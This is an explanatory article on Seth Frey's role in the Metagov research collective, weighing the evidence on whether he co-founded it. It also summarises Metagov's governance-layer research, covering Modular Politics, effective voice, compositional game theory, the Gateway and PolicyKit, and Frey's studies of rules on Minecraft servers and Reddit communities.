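# Seth Frey and Metagov: His Role and the Research Agenda

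## What is Metagov, and was Seth Frey one of its founders?

Metagov, originally the Metagovernance Project, is a nonprofit research collective that builds and studies tools that online communities can use to govern themselves. It grew out of a 2019 seminar at Harvard Law School and has been independent since January 2020. Seth Frey, a computational social scientist at the University of California, Davis, is one of its research directors. People sometimes call him a co-founder, but the documents from the founding years offer little evidence for this.

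Metagov took up the problem that online platforms limit how their users can govern themselves. Members of a Facebook group, for example, may want to elect their moderators or limit how long they serve, but the software provides no way to do either, and administrators keep their powers until they choose to give them up. Schneider, De Filippi and colleagues (2020) observed in *Modular Politics*, the paper that set out the early program, that elections, boards and term limits are normal for incorporated bodies, while online groups that want them usually have to improvise them outside the platform, with some difficulty. In its original statement of purpose, Metagov argued that users have a right to self-governance, but that online it is "not a natural right" because they can exercise it only as far as the platform's architecture allows.

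### The basic ideas, in one forum

One example is Metagov's own discussion forum, which Tan (2021) described in some detail in *The Metagovernance Project*. (Joshua Tan, a mathematician and computer scientist, was the collective's first executive director.) The forum ran on Discourse, a common forum program, and earned a little money from visitors whose browsers sent small payments to the sites they read. Each time such a visitor loaded a page, the software picked one member to receive the payments until the visitor closed or reloaded the page. It picked from a list, so somebody had to decide which members belonged on it.

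Tan gives the example of a member, Alice, who enters a payment address in her profile. A bot then opens a poll on whether to add her. The poll closes after 24 hours, once five people have voted, or as soon as one member with a high trust rating votes either way. If the proposal passes, Alice starts earning immediately.

Self-governance means that the members of a community make, change and enforce its rules. The forum's members did much of this. They decided who got paid, the software carried out their decision, and some of them could propose changes to the voting rule. The arrangement was not especially egalitarian, though, since one trusted member could end a poll before most people had seen it.

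To describe arrangements like this one, Metagov's researchers draw on the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, or IAD. It comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, and her colleagues at Indiana University. IAD is a way of setting down who may do what under which rules, and who may change the rules. Its basic unit is the "action situation", a game-like setting in which people make individual choices and collective decisions. The poll on Alice is one. Ostrom placed rules on three levels:

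- Operational rules govern everyday conduct. On the forum, these are the list of people who receive payments and the provision that each has an equal chance.
- Collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules. Here that is the polling procedure: who may vote, and when the vote closes.
- Constitutional rules govern who may change the collective-choice rules. On the forum, these are the settings that determine which members may propose a different polling procedure.

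The levels matter because a community can look democratic at one level but not at the next. If members vote on every new name but an administrator alone writes the polling procedure, the members control little beyond the list.

IAD began as a tool for analysis, but Schneider and colleagues point out that the "D" originally stood for "Design", and they want to use the framework for design. They acknowledge that critics fault IAD for relying on rational choice and focusing on individuals, which limits its ability to explain history or how people come to have their interests. IAD scholars also hadn't worked out precisely how one action situation connects to another, which is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the framework into software.

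Metagov takes its name from "metagovernance," a term it uses in two related senses. In the first sense, metagovernance is whatever enables and limits users' ability to create their own institutions. For example, before anyone on the forum could vote on Alice, an administrator had to install a payment plugin, switch it on, and add a field for payment addresses to the profile page. However the members arranged their three levels of rules, they depended on that administrator's permission. In the second sense, metagovernance is whatever governs dealings between separate institutions, such as a chat group and an open-source project, or a blockchain and a court.

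Suppose the forum's members prefer to vote on Loomio, a separate application for group decisions, and want the result to take effect on Discourse. The two programs then need interoperability, the ability to exchange data and act on each other's decisions. By August 2021, Tan and his colleagues had drafted a standard interface through which the poll on Alice could run on any of several voting services. A rule that spans two services also requires confirming that Alice's accounts on both belong to the same person, and the team had not decided whether Metagov should do this itself or leave it to someone else.

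In cryptocurrency, a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose rules or funds are run partly by software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. If the forum had kept its payment list in a blockchain program, the network would have enforced the list and no forum administrator could have quietly edited it. Tan discussed something close to this with another project, PeerKat, and concluded that Metagov would first have to build a connection to the blockchain, which he called "nontrivial".

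### Frey before and outside Metagov

Frey came to the study of institutions through cognitive science. According to his 2024 CV, he earned his doctorate at Indiana University in 2013 with a dissertation on collective dynamics in human reasoning, and Ostrom sat on his committee. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Disney Research in Zurich for two years, where he co-wrote several papers on how people behave and collaborate in the game Minecraft. He next held a fellowship at Dartmouth College, where he taught a course titled "Science of Anarchy". He joined UC Davis in 2017 and became an associate professor of communication in 2023.

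Frey specializes in using online communities as "model systems" for institutions, according to a speaker biography published in 2026 by DWeb Camp, a gathering for people who build decentralized web technology. The term comes from biology, where geneticists study fruit flies because they are plentiful and breed quickly. Frey studies game servers and Reddit forums for much the same reason. Someone who compares national constitutions has about two hundred countries to work with, while a talk Frey gave in 2019 covered an automated comparison of 5,000 small online institutions.

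Frey told UC Davis, in *What Gamers and Redditors Can Teach Us About Democracy*, that an institution's policies are essential to understanding it but have been among the hardest things for scientists to get hold of, because classifying them takes so much manual work. He and colleagues at three other universities had just won a $460,000 grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to try machine learning on large collections of policies. Beyond the science, his stated aim is to "foster democracy through the internet, one chat room at a time".

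The model is limited because a player who dislikes how a server is run can move to another, while a citizen usually can't do the same with a country. Schneider and colleagues, including Frey, make the related point that platforms of many small communities favor "exit" over "voice".

Much of this work was under way before Metagov existed. In 2019, Frey published two papers on self-governing online communities, one on a large population of them and the other on designing digital institutions that participants can change. These papers would have made him an obvious recruit for a new organization in the field, but they don't show that he founded it.

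### The founding record

According to Metagov's own history, Lawrence Lessig, a professor of constitutional law, taught a seminar at Harvard in 2019 called "Governing Virtual Worlds". Lessig had a practical interest in the subject. Takahashi reported in *Law professor Lawrence Lessig* that he was helping Klang, a Berlin studio, build the political framework for Seed, a forthcoming massively multiplayer online game. By Metagov's account, Joshua Tan, the seminar's teaching assistant, and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, developed the idea for Metagov together. They presented it to Lessig, Primavera De Filippi (another guest lecturer) and Joi Ito (Kang's mentor).

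The original plan was a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, but the project became an independent nonprofit in January 2020. Tan, Kang, De Filippi and Lessig formed the first board, with Tan as executive director.

Frey does not appear in this account, and neither do Nathan Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, who wrote *Modular Politics* with him. On its own, the omission is weak evidence that Frey was not a founder, because the history is a few paragraphs long and has no formal list of founders, and a person can help start an organization without sitting on its board.

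Frey's own CV is stronger evidence. In it, he lists the Metagovernance Project under "Affiliations" and gives his role as "Research director". He also lists himself as a "co-founder" of Bloomington Cooperative Living, a shared housing system in Indiana that he helped to start in 2008, so he would presumably have used the word for Metagov too if he thought he had founded it.

The CV does show that he was involved early. In June 2020 he moderated a session on "Metagovernance: A Governance Layer for Online Communities" at a RadicalxChange conference, and the same year he and his co-authors presented *Modular Politics* at a workshop in Delft. He also lists a 2020 award of $80,680 from Grant for the Web for the Metagovernance Project. W3C, the web standards body, described Grant for the Web as funded and led by the payments company Coil, with Mozilla and Creative Commons as founding collaborators.

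This grant is the best evidence for a larger role, so it matters who led it. Frey does not say what part he played in it. Tan wrote the progress reports to the funder. In the first, written early in 2021 under the same title as the August report, he introduces himself as "one of the founders", goes through the objectives and the hiring of a lead engineer, and credits Zhang with a piece of the software. Neither the first report nor the second mentions Frey or names a principal investigator. Writing the reports does not prove that Tan led the grant, but the most likely reading is that he ran the work and Frey had some share in the award.

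No first-hand source appears to call Frey a co-founder. Tan calls himself a "founder", and others do too. For example, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, lists him as "co-founder and research director".

The founder label probably comes from *Modular Politics*, though this is an inference and nobody has documented it. Metagov's undated profile on Karma, a platform for grant programs, traces the group's 2019 beginnings to both the Harvard course and "the collaborative work on the 'Modular Politics' paper". Metagov also placed the paper under "Foundations of Metagov" in an introductory series for its community. A reader who sees either description and looks up the paper will find five authors, and could easily take all five for founders.

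The dates do not fit this well. *Modular Politics* was first posted on May 27, 2020, more than four months after Metagov had a board and was independent. The five authors may well have started writing it in 2019, which would fit the Karma profile. But they gave their university affiliations and did not mention Metagov in the acknowledgments. This omission is weak evidence about Frey in particular, because Tan, who was certainly a founder, also left Metagov out. By October 2023, Frey was listing Metagov as an affiliation, alongside UC Davis and the Ostrom Workshop, in *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2023).

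### How the collective works

Metagov groups its activities under three pillars. "Community" covers the membership and everyone who takes part in the shared spaces, mainly a Slack workspace that anyone can ask to join by filling in a survey. "Research" covers the research directors and the projects they have raised grants for. "Operations" covers the administration that supports the other two.

Frey's title, research director, belongs to the second pillar. It can mislead because Metagov's research directors are a group of peers, most of them with jobs elsewhere. According to the Karma profile, there are 13 of them in a community of nearly 900 people. Metagov's January 2025 directory listed Frey as a research director along with De Filippi, Lessig, Zhang and several others, including Nick Vincent, a former postdoctoral researcher under Frey. The board at that time consisted of Tan, Schneider,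 the engineer Michael Zargham and B Cavello of the Aspen Institute. Frey was not on that board or the first one.

The research directors meet monthly, and outsiders may watch. Day-to-day work happens in projects, some of which are formal working groups with named leads. Metagov's project table lists Tan as the lead of one on software agreements. The best-known regular event is the Metagov Seminar, an hour each Wednesday in which researchers and practitioners present work on online governance to anyone who attends. Metagov also holds a community call every two weeks, which any member can propose and host.

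Metagov has many sources of funding. The Henry Luce Foundation awarded it $200,000 in November 2021 for the *Metagov Phase 3 Project*. Metagov also thanks the NSF, the Internet Archive, the Future of Life Institute, Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab and its dues-paying members. A large part of the list comes from the blockchain industry, including the Ethereum and Filecoin foundations, Gitcoin, Aragon and Arbitrum. Metagov therefore receives some of its income from DAOs, which it also studies. It lends its legal and financial standing to smaller projects as well. For example, it is the fiscal host for the Grant Innovation Lab, which studies grant programs and raises its own funds.

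Frey does not connect his two larger grants with Metagov. In 2020, the year of the $80,680 award, he shared in a $3.4 million NSF grant on what makes open-source software projects succeed. In 2022 he shared in another, of about $750,000, on handing such projects over to community governance.

Metagov has had three executive directors. Tan held the post from the start and still had it in October 2022, when Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, listed him under that title. Eugene Leventhal, previously the operations director, took over in 2023, first as interim director and later permanently. Liz Barry succeeded him in 2024. She came from the Computational Democracy Project, a nonprofit she set up with the creators of Polis to look after that tool's code and methods. Polis is used to find points of agreement in large groups. Barry was still executive director in March 2026, when she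 spoke at the SoCal Linux Expo about choosing the boards of technical organizations by lottery.

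## What is a governance layer, and how would it work?

A governance layer is shared software, built on common standards, that communities on different platforms could use to run their own decision procedures. A group could add a jury or an election to the forum, game or chat program it already uses. Schneider and colleagues call their version Modular Politics. They start from the observation that community software mostly lacks juries, political parties, term limits and formal debates. Operators of FidoNet, an early network of bulletin boards, had a program for managing votes, and Loomio offers several voting methods today, but most people on social platforms never get to try such tools.

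The proposal takes from IAD the idea that action situations nest inside one another and that participants can rearrange them. It has four goals. Modularity means that people can build a system by making, importing and arranging parts. Expressiveness means that the parts can carry out as wide a range of procedures as possible, including autocratic ones. Portability means that a community can reuse a tool from another platform. Interoperability means that systems on different platforms can work together, as when a vote on Loomio takes effect on Discourse. Modularity and expressiveness conflict because parts fit together only if they have standard features. Schneider and colleagues accept that this may mean giving up some variety.

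### The parts and who controls them

The paper introduces its terms through an invented multiplayer game, but it also gives a more everyday example, a social-media group where several thousand people share news about sculpture. The table applies the terms to that group.

| Term | Meaning | In the sculpture group |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The underlying software | The social network |
| Instance | One installation of Modular Politics on a Platform | The network's installation |
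| Org | A semi-autonomous unit of governance, which can contain smaller ones | The group |
| Module | A software package that carries out a procedure | A jury |
| Policy | An editable setting of a Module | The number of jurors |
| User | A person or bot that can act | A member |
| Resource | An object or action that Users can affect | A post |
| Monitor | A Module that can only read and report | A bot that counts verdicts |
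| Permissions | Policies that determine who may do what | Who may propose a new Module |

Modules connect through typed inputs and outputs. A type is a kind of data, such as a User or a decision. If one Module produces a decision and another accepts decisions, a community can join them, even when they run on separate servers. In the invented game, two guilds sign a contract this way, and if one guild breaks it, a Module automatically pays restitution to the other. Anyone who can use a Module can also read its code.

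The platform's operator decides what the Instance may govern and who has access to it. An Org inherits the Instance's restrictions, and an Org inside another Org also inherits the larger one's restrictions. Within these limits, an operator can fix the set of Modules in advance or install a Module that lets members add others and change Policies themselves. Members govern themselves in any strong sense only if the operator does the latter.

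Schneider and colleagues considered three ways to deliver a governance layer. A central cloud service would be convenient and could charge fees to fund its development, but some groups would hesitate to trust an outsider with their governance. A blockchain would remove the central provider but add token costs and scaling problems. They preferred an open standard (a published description that anyone can implement) along with open-source software libraries.

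They did not write the standard, and they left security and database design for later. Still, the model implies much of what a standard would have to specify:

- how a Module declares its inputs and outputs
- how an Instance translates a platform's accounts and posts into Users and Resources
- how permissions work and pass from one level to the next
- how one Instance calls another, and how outsiders inspect a Module's code

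The standard would also let platforms leave out features they don't need. This should make adoption easier, but two platforms could both follow the standard and still be unable to exchange anything. PolicyKit and Metagov Gateway are attempts to build parts of the design.

### A jury, step by step

The founders of the sculpture group have installed a Module through which members can propose changes and pass them by a majority of active members. In the paper's example, the jury then comes about as follows:

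1. Some members post sculptures that others find obscene. Members propose rules about what to allow, and several pass.
2. The founders, who moderate by default, remove posts under these rules. Members complain that they are doing it sloppily and without explanation.
3. A member proposes a jury Module, and the majority approves it.
4. From then on, a post disappears as soon as a user flags it, and the software asks five randomly selected volunteers for a verdict. Jurors who support removal have to say which rule the post broke.
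5. If no juror objects, the post stays down permanently. Otherwise it reappears.

Some members come to think the jury censors too much. They can't win a vote to abolish it, but they pass a proposal for a bot that publishes how many posts users flagged and how the juries voted. The statistics show which rules confuse jurors, so members write clearer ones.

The procedure protects authors much less before the verdict than at it. A single juror can save a post, but any user can hide any post until the jury answers. The paper does not address this, though a Policy could limit how often each member may flag posts.

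The paper's example stays on one platform, but its components can also illustrate how a jury might be extended to another. Suppose the group opens a room on a chat platform and wants its jury there too. It could copy the Module, but the chat platform would need its own Instance. Its operator would have to register members as Users and messages as Resources, and permit the Module to hide and restore messages. The group would then recruit new jurors and set the Policies again, and every case could be handled within the chat platform.

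Alternatively, the group could keep one jury on the forum and send it the disputes from the chat room. This requires much more cooperation:

| Step | Data that must pass | Permission required |
|---|---|---|
| A chat member flags a message | The message, some of the surrounding conversation and the chat room's rules | The chat room lets the Module send messages out, and the forum's jury accepts outside requests |
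| The forum selects jurors | Proof of which forum and chat accounts belong to the same person, so that authors don't judge themselves | Both platforms allow the matching |
| The jury decides | The verdict and the rule it relied on | The chat room lets an outside verdict hide or restore a message |
| The bot reports | Counts of flags and verdicts | Read-only access on both platforms |

If the chat operator forbids outside requests, no group on that platform can accept them, even if its members vote to. Members may also have good reasons to refuse. *Trust and Friction* (2025), a paper on how communities govern the flow of information, points out that groups sharing intimate or marginalized experiences may want their content to stay inside a defined safe space. Every case heard by a jury on another platform takes content outside that space.

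### Why complaining and leaving may not be enough

The members of the sculpture group could have kept complaining, or left. The economist Albert Hirschman made these two options famous in 1970 as "voice", expressing dissatisfaction to whoever is in charge, and "exit", quitting a group or no longer buying a product. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up.

In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) distinguish affective voice, which seeks to move or persuade people, from effective voice, which "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes". They write, "If affective voice is the debate, effective voice is the vote." Online platforms offer plenty of affective voice. Members can post complaints, sign petitions or click reactions, but moderators don't have to act on any of it. In the sculpture group, the complaints about the founders were affective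 voice and the vote for a jury was effective voice.

They also revise Hirschman's account of exit. Leaving a Facebook group takes one click, but leaving Facebook can mean losing touch with people. The company may even benefit when a user leaves a group in anger, because it learns something about that user that is useful to its advertisers. The threat of exit therefore puts less pressure on a platform than on an ordinary firm.

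They propose remedies such as rules that bind administrators, procedures for electing and removing them, and petitions that take effect at a known threshold. In Madrid, for example, the city council had to consider any proposal on the CONSUL platform that 1% of the population supported. They also suggest that reaching a certain size could trigger a referendum on whether a community should keep its current form of government.

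The two kinds of voice are less distinct than the slogan suggests. Frey and Schneider themselves mention a revolt in which Reddit moderators forced out a chief executive without any binding procedure. Binding procedures can also fail. In 2009, Facebook put a policy change to a vote, and about 600,000 people took part, 1% of the 60 million needed to make the result binding. Frey and Schneider list several possible reasons for the low turnout, from laziness to dislike of both options, and conclude that whether users would take part in governance depends on the circumstances. That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't establish that users want effective voice.

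Voting on one decision also gives people less power than having a say in how the group decides. In *This Place Does What It Was Built For*, Frey, Krafft and Keegan (2019) argue that digital institutions need a "constitutional layer" through which participants can change the rules for changing rules. They object to a tradition of community design in which the designer is seen as a single person who adjusts incentives, with little attention to who gets that role. The preprint by Frey, Keegan and Krafft works through three cases.

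Bitcoin is the clearest failure. Its software limits how many transactions fit into each block of the ledger. The limit benefits the miners who add blocks, because scarcity keeps fees high, but buyers and sellers may wait days for a transaction to go through. Bitcoin had no formal procedure for settling this conflict. To change even a minor rule, somebody had to copy the code, edit it and persuade everyone to move to the new version. Ethereum faced the same problem in 2016 after a hacker diverted millions of dollars from an early DAO. After weeks of argument, the Ethereum Foundation improvised a kind of vote and rewrote the ledger to undo the theft.

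The second case is METRC, the system in which Colorado requires cannabis businesses to track every plant from seed to sale. Its designers adapted it from software for perishable foods and pharmaceuticals without much input from growers or shops. Tags ran short, the database went down, and new products didn't fit the system's categories. The system stabilized after regulators began meeting with groups of users and opened it to outside software. The paper counts this as participation in constitutional change, but it doesn't say that the user groups could bind the regulators. By the stricter definition in *Effective Voice*, the groups seem to have had affective voice, which was enough for the system to stabilize.

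Minecraft servers do well with even less. Most are small autocracies, but players can easily switch servers, so administrators have to keep them happy. Holders of a cryptocurrency can also leave, but it is harder, and a currency is only useful if other people keep using it. The comparison suggests that communities need a constitutional layer most where leaving is hard. The three cases can't establish this as a general rule, since the researchers chose them partly based on their own expertise.

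### Institutions as joined games

A governance layer needs some account of what happens when people connect one procedure to another. On his website, Frey groups Modular Politics with a second project, compositional game theory, under the question "What would a Governance API look like?" (An API is an interface through which programs call each other.) He describes his part in the second project as "supporting" Jules Hedges, Philipp Zahn and Joshua Tan, although their joint paper credits all four equally.

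*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2023) treats institutions as "open games". An ordinary game in economics has fixed players, choices and payoffs. An open game also has inputs and outputs, so the result of one can feed into the next. Modelers can arrange games in sequence or side by side, substitute one for another, or let the result of one determine which game comes next. This last operation can represent a political process whose outcome is a new set of rules. If the input and output types match, the combination is always another valid open game, although it may be a bad institution.

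One of their models covers irrigation in Nepal, where farmers near the head of a canal can take the water before it reaches those at the tail. Each plot is a copy of the same module, which takes in a farmer, a water level and possibly a penalty, and outputs the water level for the next plot. The canal starts with 10 units and serves three farmers. A farmer can "crack" the gate, which yields 2 units, or "flood" the field, which yields 5 if that much is left. These payoffs come from the code in the preprint, first posted in 2021.

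If all three crack, each gets 2 but could get 5 by flooding, so the arrangement isn't stable. If all three flood, the first two use up the water and the third gets nothing. All three flooding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Adding a monitor changes the payoffs. The monitor collects 20% of what each farmer takes and spends 1 unit of effort on the work. While the monitor works, a farmer who floods also loses 70% to a penalty. A farmer then gets 1.6 from cracking (2 minus 20%) and 0.5 from flooding (5 minus 90%), so the farmers crack. The monitor collects 1.2 from the three farmers and keeps 0.2 after subtracting the effort, compared with nothing for shirking, so the monitor works. The researchers also checked all 32 combinations of choices in a version with four farmers, the first of whom is also the monitor. The only equilibrium was the one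 in which the monitor works and everyone cracks.

The details of the monitor's pay matter a lot. In another version, with the monitor's wage, penalty and cost all at zero, the fair outcome was an equilibrium, but so was one in which the monitor shirked and the first two farmers flooded. In a further run, the monitor earned a wage of 0.1 for work that cost 0.2, so it ended up with 1.9 if it worked and 2.0 if it shirked. Frey and colleagues concluded that only a careful combination of mechanisms could stabilize equal sharing. The sculpture group's jurors are in a similar position to the monitor, since reviewing posts takes time and nobody pays them for it.

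The model covers a single season, while real farmers meet again every year, and its players care only about their payoffs. Frey and colleagues offer a convenient way to build and compare institutions. In a conventional table of the game with three farmers and a monitor, changing the cost of monitoring means editing 8 of the 16 outcomes, while the compositional version needs only a minor adjustment. The researchers don't claim to have found a faster way to solve games, and they warn that a large combination of games may have dozens or hundreds of solutions.

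### Objections to the design

The most serious problem is that platform owners may not want to give up power. Every permission in Modular Politics comes from the operator, so a company that dislikes the idea can decline to install it. In *Decentralizing Platform Power*, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang (2023) show how much discretion owners have. They describe platforms as having a top level (usually a company), a middle level of communities and a bottom level of users. They ask how much the communities' responsibilities overlap with those of the top level, whether users can belong to several communities at once, and how much autonomy, authority and support the communities have.

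Reddit and Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, both have a middle level made up of many communities with their own rules. Reddit can ban a community, but nobody at the top of Mastodon can. A company can also keep control less visibly, by imposing reporting requirements or threatening sanctions. Jhaver and colleagues found few ways for communities to exert authority over the levels above them. Reddit's council of moderators, for example, can advise the company but cannot sanction it.

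Frey and Schneider suggest that platforms might gain more loyal users by sharing power, but they concede that designers don't currently seem to see a need to, because users find it so hard to leave. Companies do sometimes adopt a community's tools. Reddit made Automod, an automated moderation tool, standard after many communities had taken it up voluntarily. But Automod saves moderators work without limiting what Reddit can do, so its adoption doesn't show that a company would accept an elected board with power over it.

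Schneider and colleagues present Modular Politics as a complement to changes in ownership, business models and public policy. That is probably right, but it leaves open how to get platforms to give up power. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) proposes giving communities primary authority and leaving platforms a list of specified powers, with the boundary settled through collective bargaining. The law could make a platform's protection from liability for users' content depend on having such a structure. Without changes like these, Modular Politics has better prospects on servers that communities run themselves, though even there the administrator has to agree to be bound by it.

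It is also unclear whether a module would mean the same thing in a new community. Portable tools are needed, since moderators in separate communities often build the same ones without knowing it. But Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, give some reason for caution. They collected 10,183 snapshots of the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities between 2011 and 2023. Rules did spread between communities, especially through moderators who served in several. Communities on similar topics copied each other's rules about content but resisted copying operational and behavioral ones.

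Rules about enforcement were also the least stable. The researchers counted 108 changes for every 100 observations of such a rule, against 70 for rules about off-topic posts. A jury is an enforcement procedure, the kind of rule that communities seem to have the most trouble getting right. The study covers written rules rather than software, and the language model that categorized them agreed with the human consensus 67% of the time. Van Koevering and colleagues also found that communities add rules easily and rarely remove them, a habit that a library of ready-made modules could encourage.

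Schneider and colleagues' partial reply is that communities can edit a module's Policies to suit themselves. This works for the number of jurors, but less well when the procedure itself doesn't suit the setting, as when a jury restores a chat message a day after the conversation has moved on. Schneider and colleagues admit that a standard may carry political biases they haven't examined, and they hope to find these through user testing.

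Finally, formal rules may miss the informal norms that hold a community together. Frey and Schneider note that on Wikipedia, norms among users do more than the software to keep administrators accountable. They worry that communities with voting tools might neglect the slower work of building consensus, and that transparent procedures are easier to manipulate. Schneider and colleagues say that no computational system can capture everything people do when they govern themselves. They defend formal rules by arguing that groups without them still have rulers, who are harder to identify and remove.

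Another of the paper's invented examples shows how much they think software can do. The founder of an open-source project, tired of running it alone, sets up elected bodies and steps back. People keep deferring to her, and the new leaders complain that they lack the mandate to do their jobs. The leaders publish statistics on who takes part in governance, which shames more developers into participating, and these developers begin to listen to each other more than to her. Eventually she runs for a seat and wins.

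## What has Metagov built, and what do Frey's studies show?

Metagov has built software for connecting communities' tools, as well as templates, databases and technical standards. Many toolmakers have joined this work, but there is little evidence that communities use the results to govern themselves. Frey has mainly studied how existing communities write rules and which of those communities last. He and his co-authors have found that larger communities tend to have more rules. They have not tested whether better tools produce better governance.

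### One hub for many tools

Metagov's most direct attempt at a governance layer was the Metagov Gateway, a hub for connecting the separate programs an online community often uses to talk, vote and keep its money. Linking every pair of nine services directly would take 36 links, but connecting each one to a hub takes only nine.

The Gateway was meant to be that hub. Metagov listed nine supported services: the chat programs Discord and Slack, the Discourse forum software, Loomio for voting, GitHub for shared code, Open Collective for shared funds, the NEAR blockchain, SourceCred (which scores members' contributions) and Web Monetization (browser payments, which Metagov's own forum collected).

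PolicyKit supplied the rules, which members write as short functions that decide whether an action someone has started may go ahead (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020). The action can be an ordinary post or a change to the rules themselves, so a community can also use PolicyKit to change how it makes rules. To show its range, Zhang and her co-authors programmed a random jury, a multi-stage caucus, a reputation system and a promotion procedure based on how Wikipedia chooses its administrators.

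Suppose a club chats on Slack, votes on Loomio and pays its bills through Open Collective, and its members must vote on any expense above $200. The two programs would handle a $300 expense roughly like this:

1. A member submits the expense on Open Collective. The Gateway picks up the request and passes it to PolicyKit.
2. PolicyKit applies the club's rule, holds the expense, and has the Gateway open a poll on Loomio and post the link on Slack.
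3. When the poll closes, the Gateway returns the result to PolicyKit.
4. PolicyKit then has the Gateway approve or reject the expense on Open Collective.

Nobody has to copy the result by hand, and a treasurer can't quietly ignore it. But the Gateway still needs permission to act on each service, and programmers have to repair a connection whenever a service changes its interface.

In June 2024, Metagov announced that it had mostly folded the Gateway's development into PolicyKit. The notice gives no reason, but cost was probably a large part of it. That April, Tan, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had begun drafting a specification that took another approach in *Interoperable Deliberative Tools*. They named the Gateway as an example of connecting tools through APIs, which they called "often too expensive for many projects". Tan and Zhang, two of the paper's four authors, had worked on the Gateway.

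### From live connections to shared files

The new approach used flat files, which are plain data files such as spreadsheets. One tool exports its results as a file and another reads it. This takes much less work than maintaining a live connection, but it also does less. A file can carry the comments from an online discussion into a voting program, but it can't approve the club's expense. The newer project began with an easier problem than the one the Gateway was meant to solve.

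It grew into the Interoperable Deliberative Tools cohort, a group of teams that make software for structured discussion and decision-making. According to Metagov (2025), the Mina Foundation funded Aviv Ovadya, the founding research director, in May 2024 to start a grant program of apparently $200,000. The cohort first met in July 2024, with 21 tools, and later moved from flat files to shared infrastructure, according to Metagov's event page *Interoperable Deliberative Tools*. By the time of Metagov's *Project Update* (2026), more than 30 teams and individuals were taking part.

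One product of the cohort is a shared vocabulary for civic software. In *Towards Interoperability*, Hughes, DeSota and colleagues propose it as a way for platforms such as Voice to Vision and Assemblis to exchange data without misreading each other's categories. CrownShy, which works with Metagov on a series of public calls, is building a "switchboard" called Comhairle to connect open-source discussion tools. Its idea is fairly close to the Gateway's, but for a narrower set of tools.

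Metagov's other projects include CommunityRule, Govbase and DAOstar. CommunityRule is a web application for writing and sharing a simple constitution, either from a template or from scratch. It produces a document, so members still have to carry out the rules themselves. Govbase is a database of projects and organizations in online governance. DAOstar brings together companies and developers that make software for DAOs. Its main standard, EIP-4824, gives DAOs a common way to publish information about their members, proposals and rules so that other programs can read it.

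| Project | Led by | Documented use | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Tan, with Zhang | Connectors for nine services | Mostly part of PolicyKit since 2024 |
| PolicyKit | Zhang | Demonstrations such as the jury and caucus | Unclear |
| CommunityRule | Schneider | A public library of templates | Unclear |
| Govbase | Tan, Ellie Rennie and Michael Zargham | Research on DAOs | Unclear |
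| DAOstar | Tan | Work on integrations with DAOhaus and Superdao | Unclear |
| Interoperable Deliberative Tools | Ovadya at the start | More than 30 teams and individuals | Active |

The documented use consists mostly of connectors, demonstrations and participating teams, rather than communities that made decisions with the software. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* that newer self-governance tools, including PolicyKit and Modular Politics, "remain mostly research products". Frey and Zhang, who helped design the tools, are co-authors of that paper.

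Frey seems to have had little to do with building them. Metagov does not list him as a lead or member of the first five projects in the table, and he is not an author of the cohort's draft specification. His clearest connection to the software is the 2020 Grant for the Web award, which helped pay for Metagov's early engineering.

### What goes with success on a game server

Frey's best-known evidence on self-governance comes from Minecraft, a building game that people can host on their own servers. Whoever sets up a server starts with complete control and can install plugins, small programs that add rules. One plugin creates private storage so that players can't steal from each other, and another limits the size of the world to save disk space.

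For *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2019) contacted 370,000 servers several times a day over two years. They excluded professional servers and any that were disconnected, lasted less than a month or gave incomplete information about their plugins, which left 5,216 servers.

They measured a server's success by the size of its core group, meaning the players who returned at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Only 35% of administrators attracted a core group larger than just themselves, and fewer than 5% attracted one of more than four people.

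Among the 1,837 servers with at least minimal success, each additional governance plugin was associated with a player limit about 6% higher. Administrators set this limit, so it measures the size they are aiming for. Additional plugins were not clearly associated with a larger core group on servers in general, but they were on larger servers. With each doubling of the player limit, the increase in core group associated with one more plugin rose by about two percentage points.

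On larger servers, the plugins associated with success were those that managed physical resources such as memory and processing power. Plugins that strengthened the administrator were more common on larger servers, but they did not predict a larger core group. Frey and Sumner still take their findings to support the idea that communities benefit from a strong administrator. They suggest that players prefer such servers and would leave a badly run one. They may be right, but the regressions offer little support for this. People who want big servers may simply install more tools for controlling them.

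Frey and Sumner also argue that good management has to come before a large core group, because a server can't keep one if it is constantly slow or full of vandals. They concede that the causation could run the other way, with a large core group leading administrators to put more effort into governance, or that a charismatic leader could produce both.

### The same pattern on other platforms

Frey, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing online goods*, studied 9,855 Minecraft servers, 67,462 Reddit communities and 45 unlicensed servers for World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. The Minecraft data came from the earlier project, so that part isn't an independent check. For each community, they counted written rules (or governance plugins, in Minecraft) and compared the total with the community's age, size and activity, where the platform supplied these.

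Larger communities had more rules. An increase of one unit in the logarithm of size was associated with about 7% more rules on Reddit and 32% more plugins in Minecraft, before allowing for interactions with age and activity. The results for age were mixed. World of Warcraft servers had about 0.7% more rules for each month of age, while on Reddit age by itself was associated with slightly fewer. The models accounted for only 7% to 17% of the variation in the number of rules. Many of the communities were barely active. In nearly four out of five on Reddit, nobody posted as many as five comments in the month studied.

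Frey and colleagues also sorted the rules by type, using a classifier they trained on human labels. About 84% set out what members should or must do without naming a penalty. The researchers infer that online communities need explicit threats much less than guidance. I am cautious about this inference, since members may know that a moderator can ban them even if the rule doesn't include a penalty. The human coders also agreed only moderately on these types, with a reliability score of 0.51, below the usual standard of 0.80.

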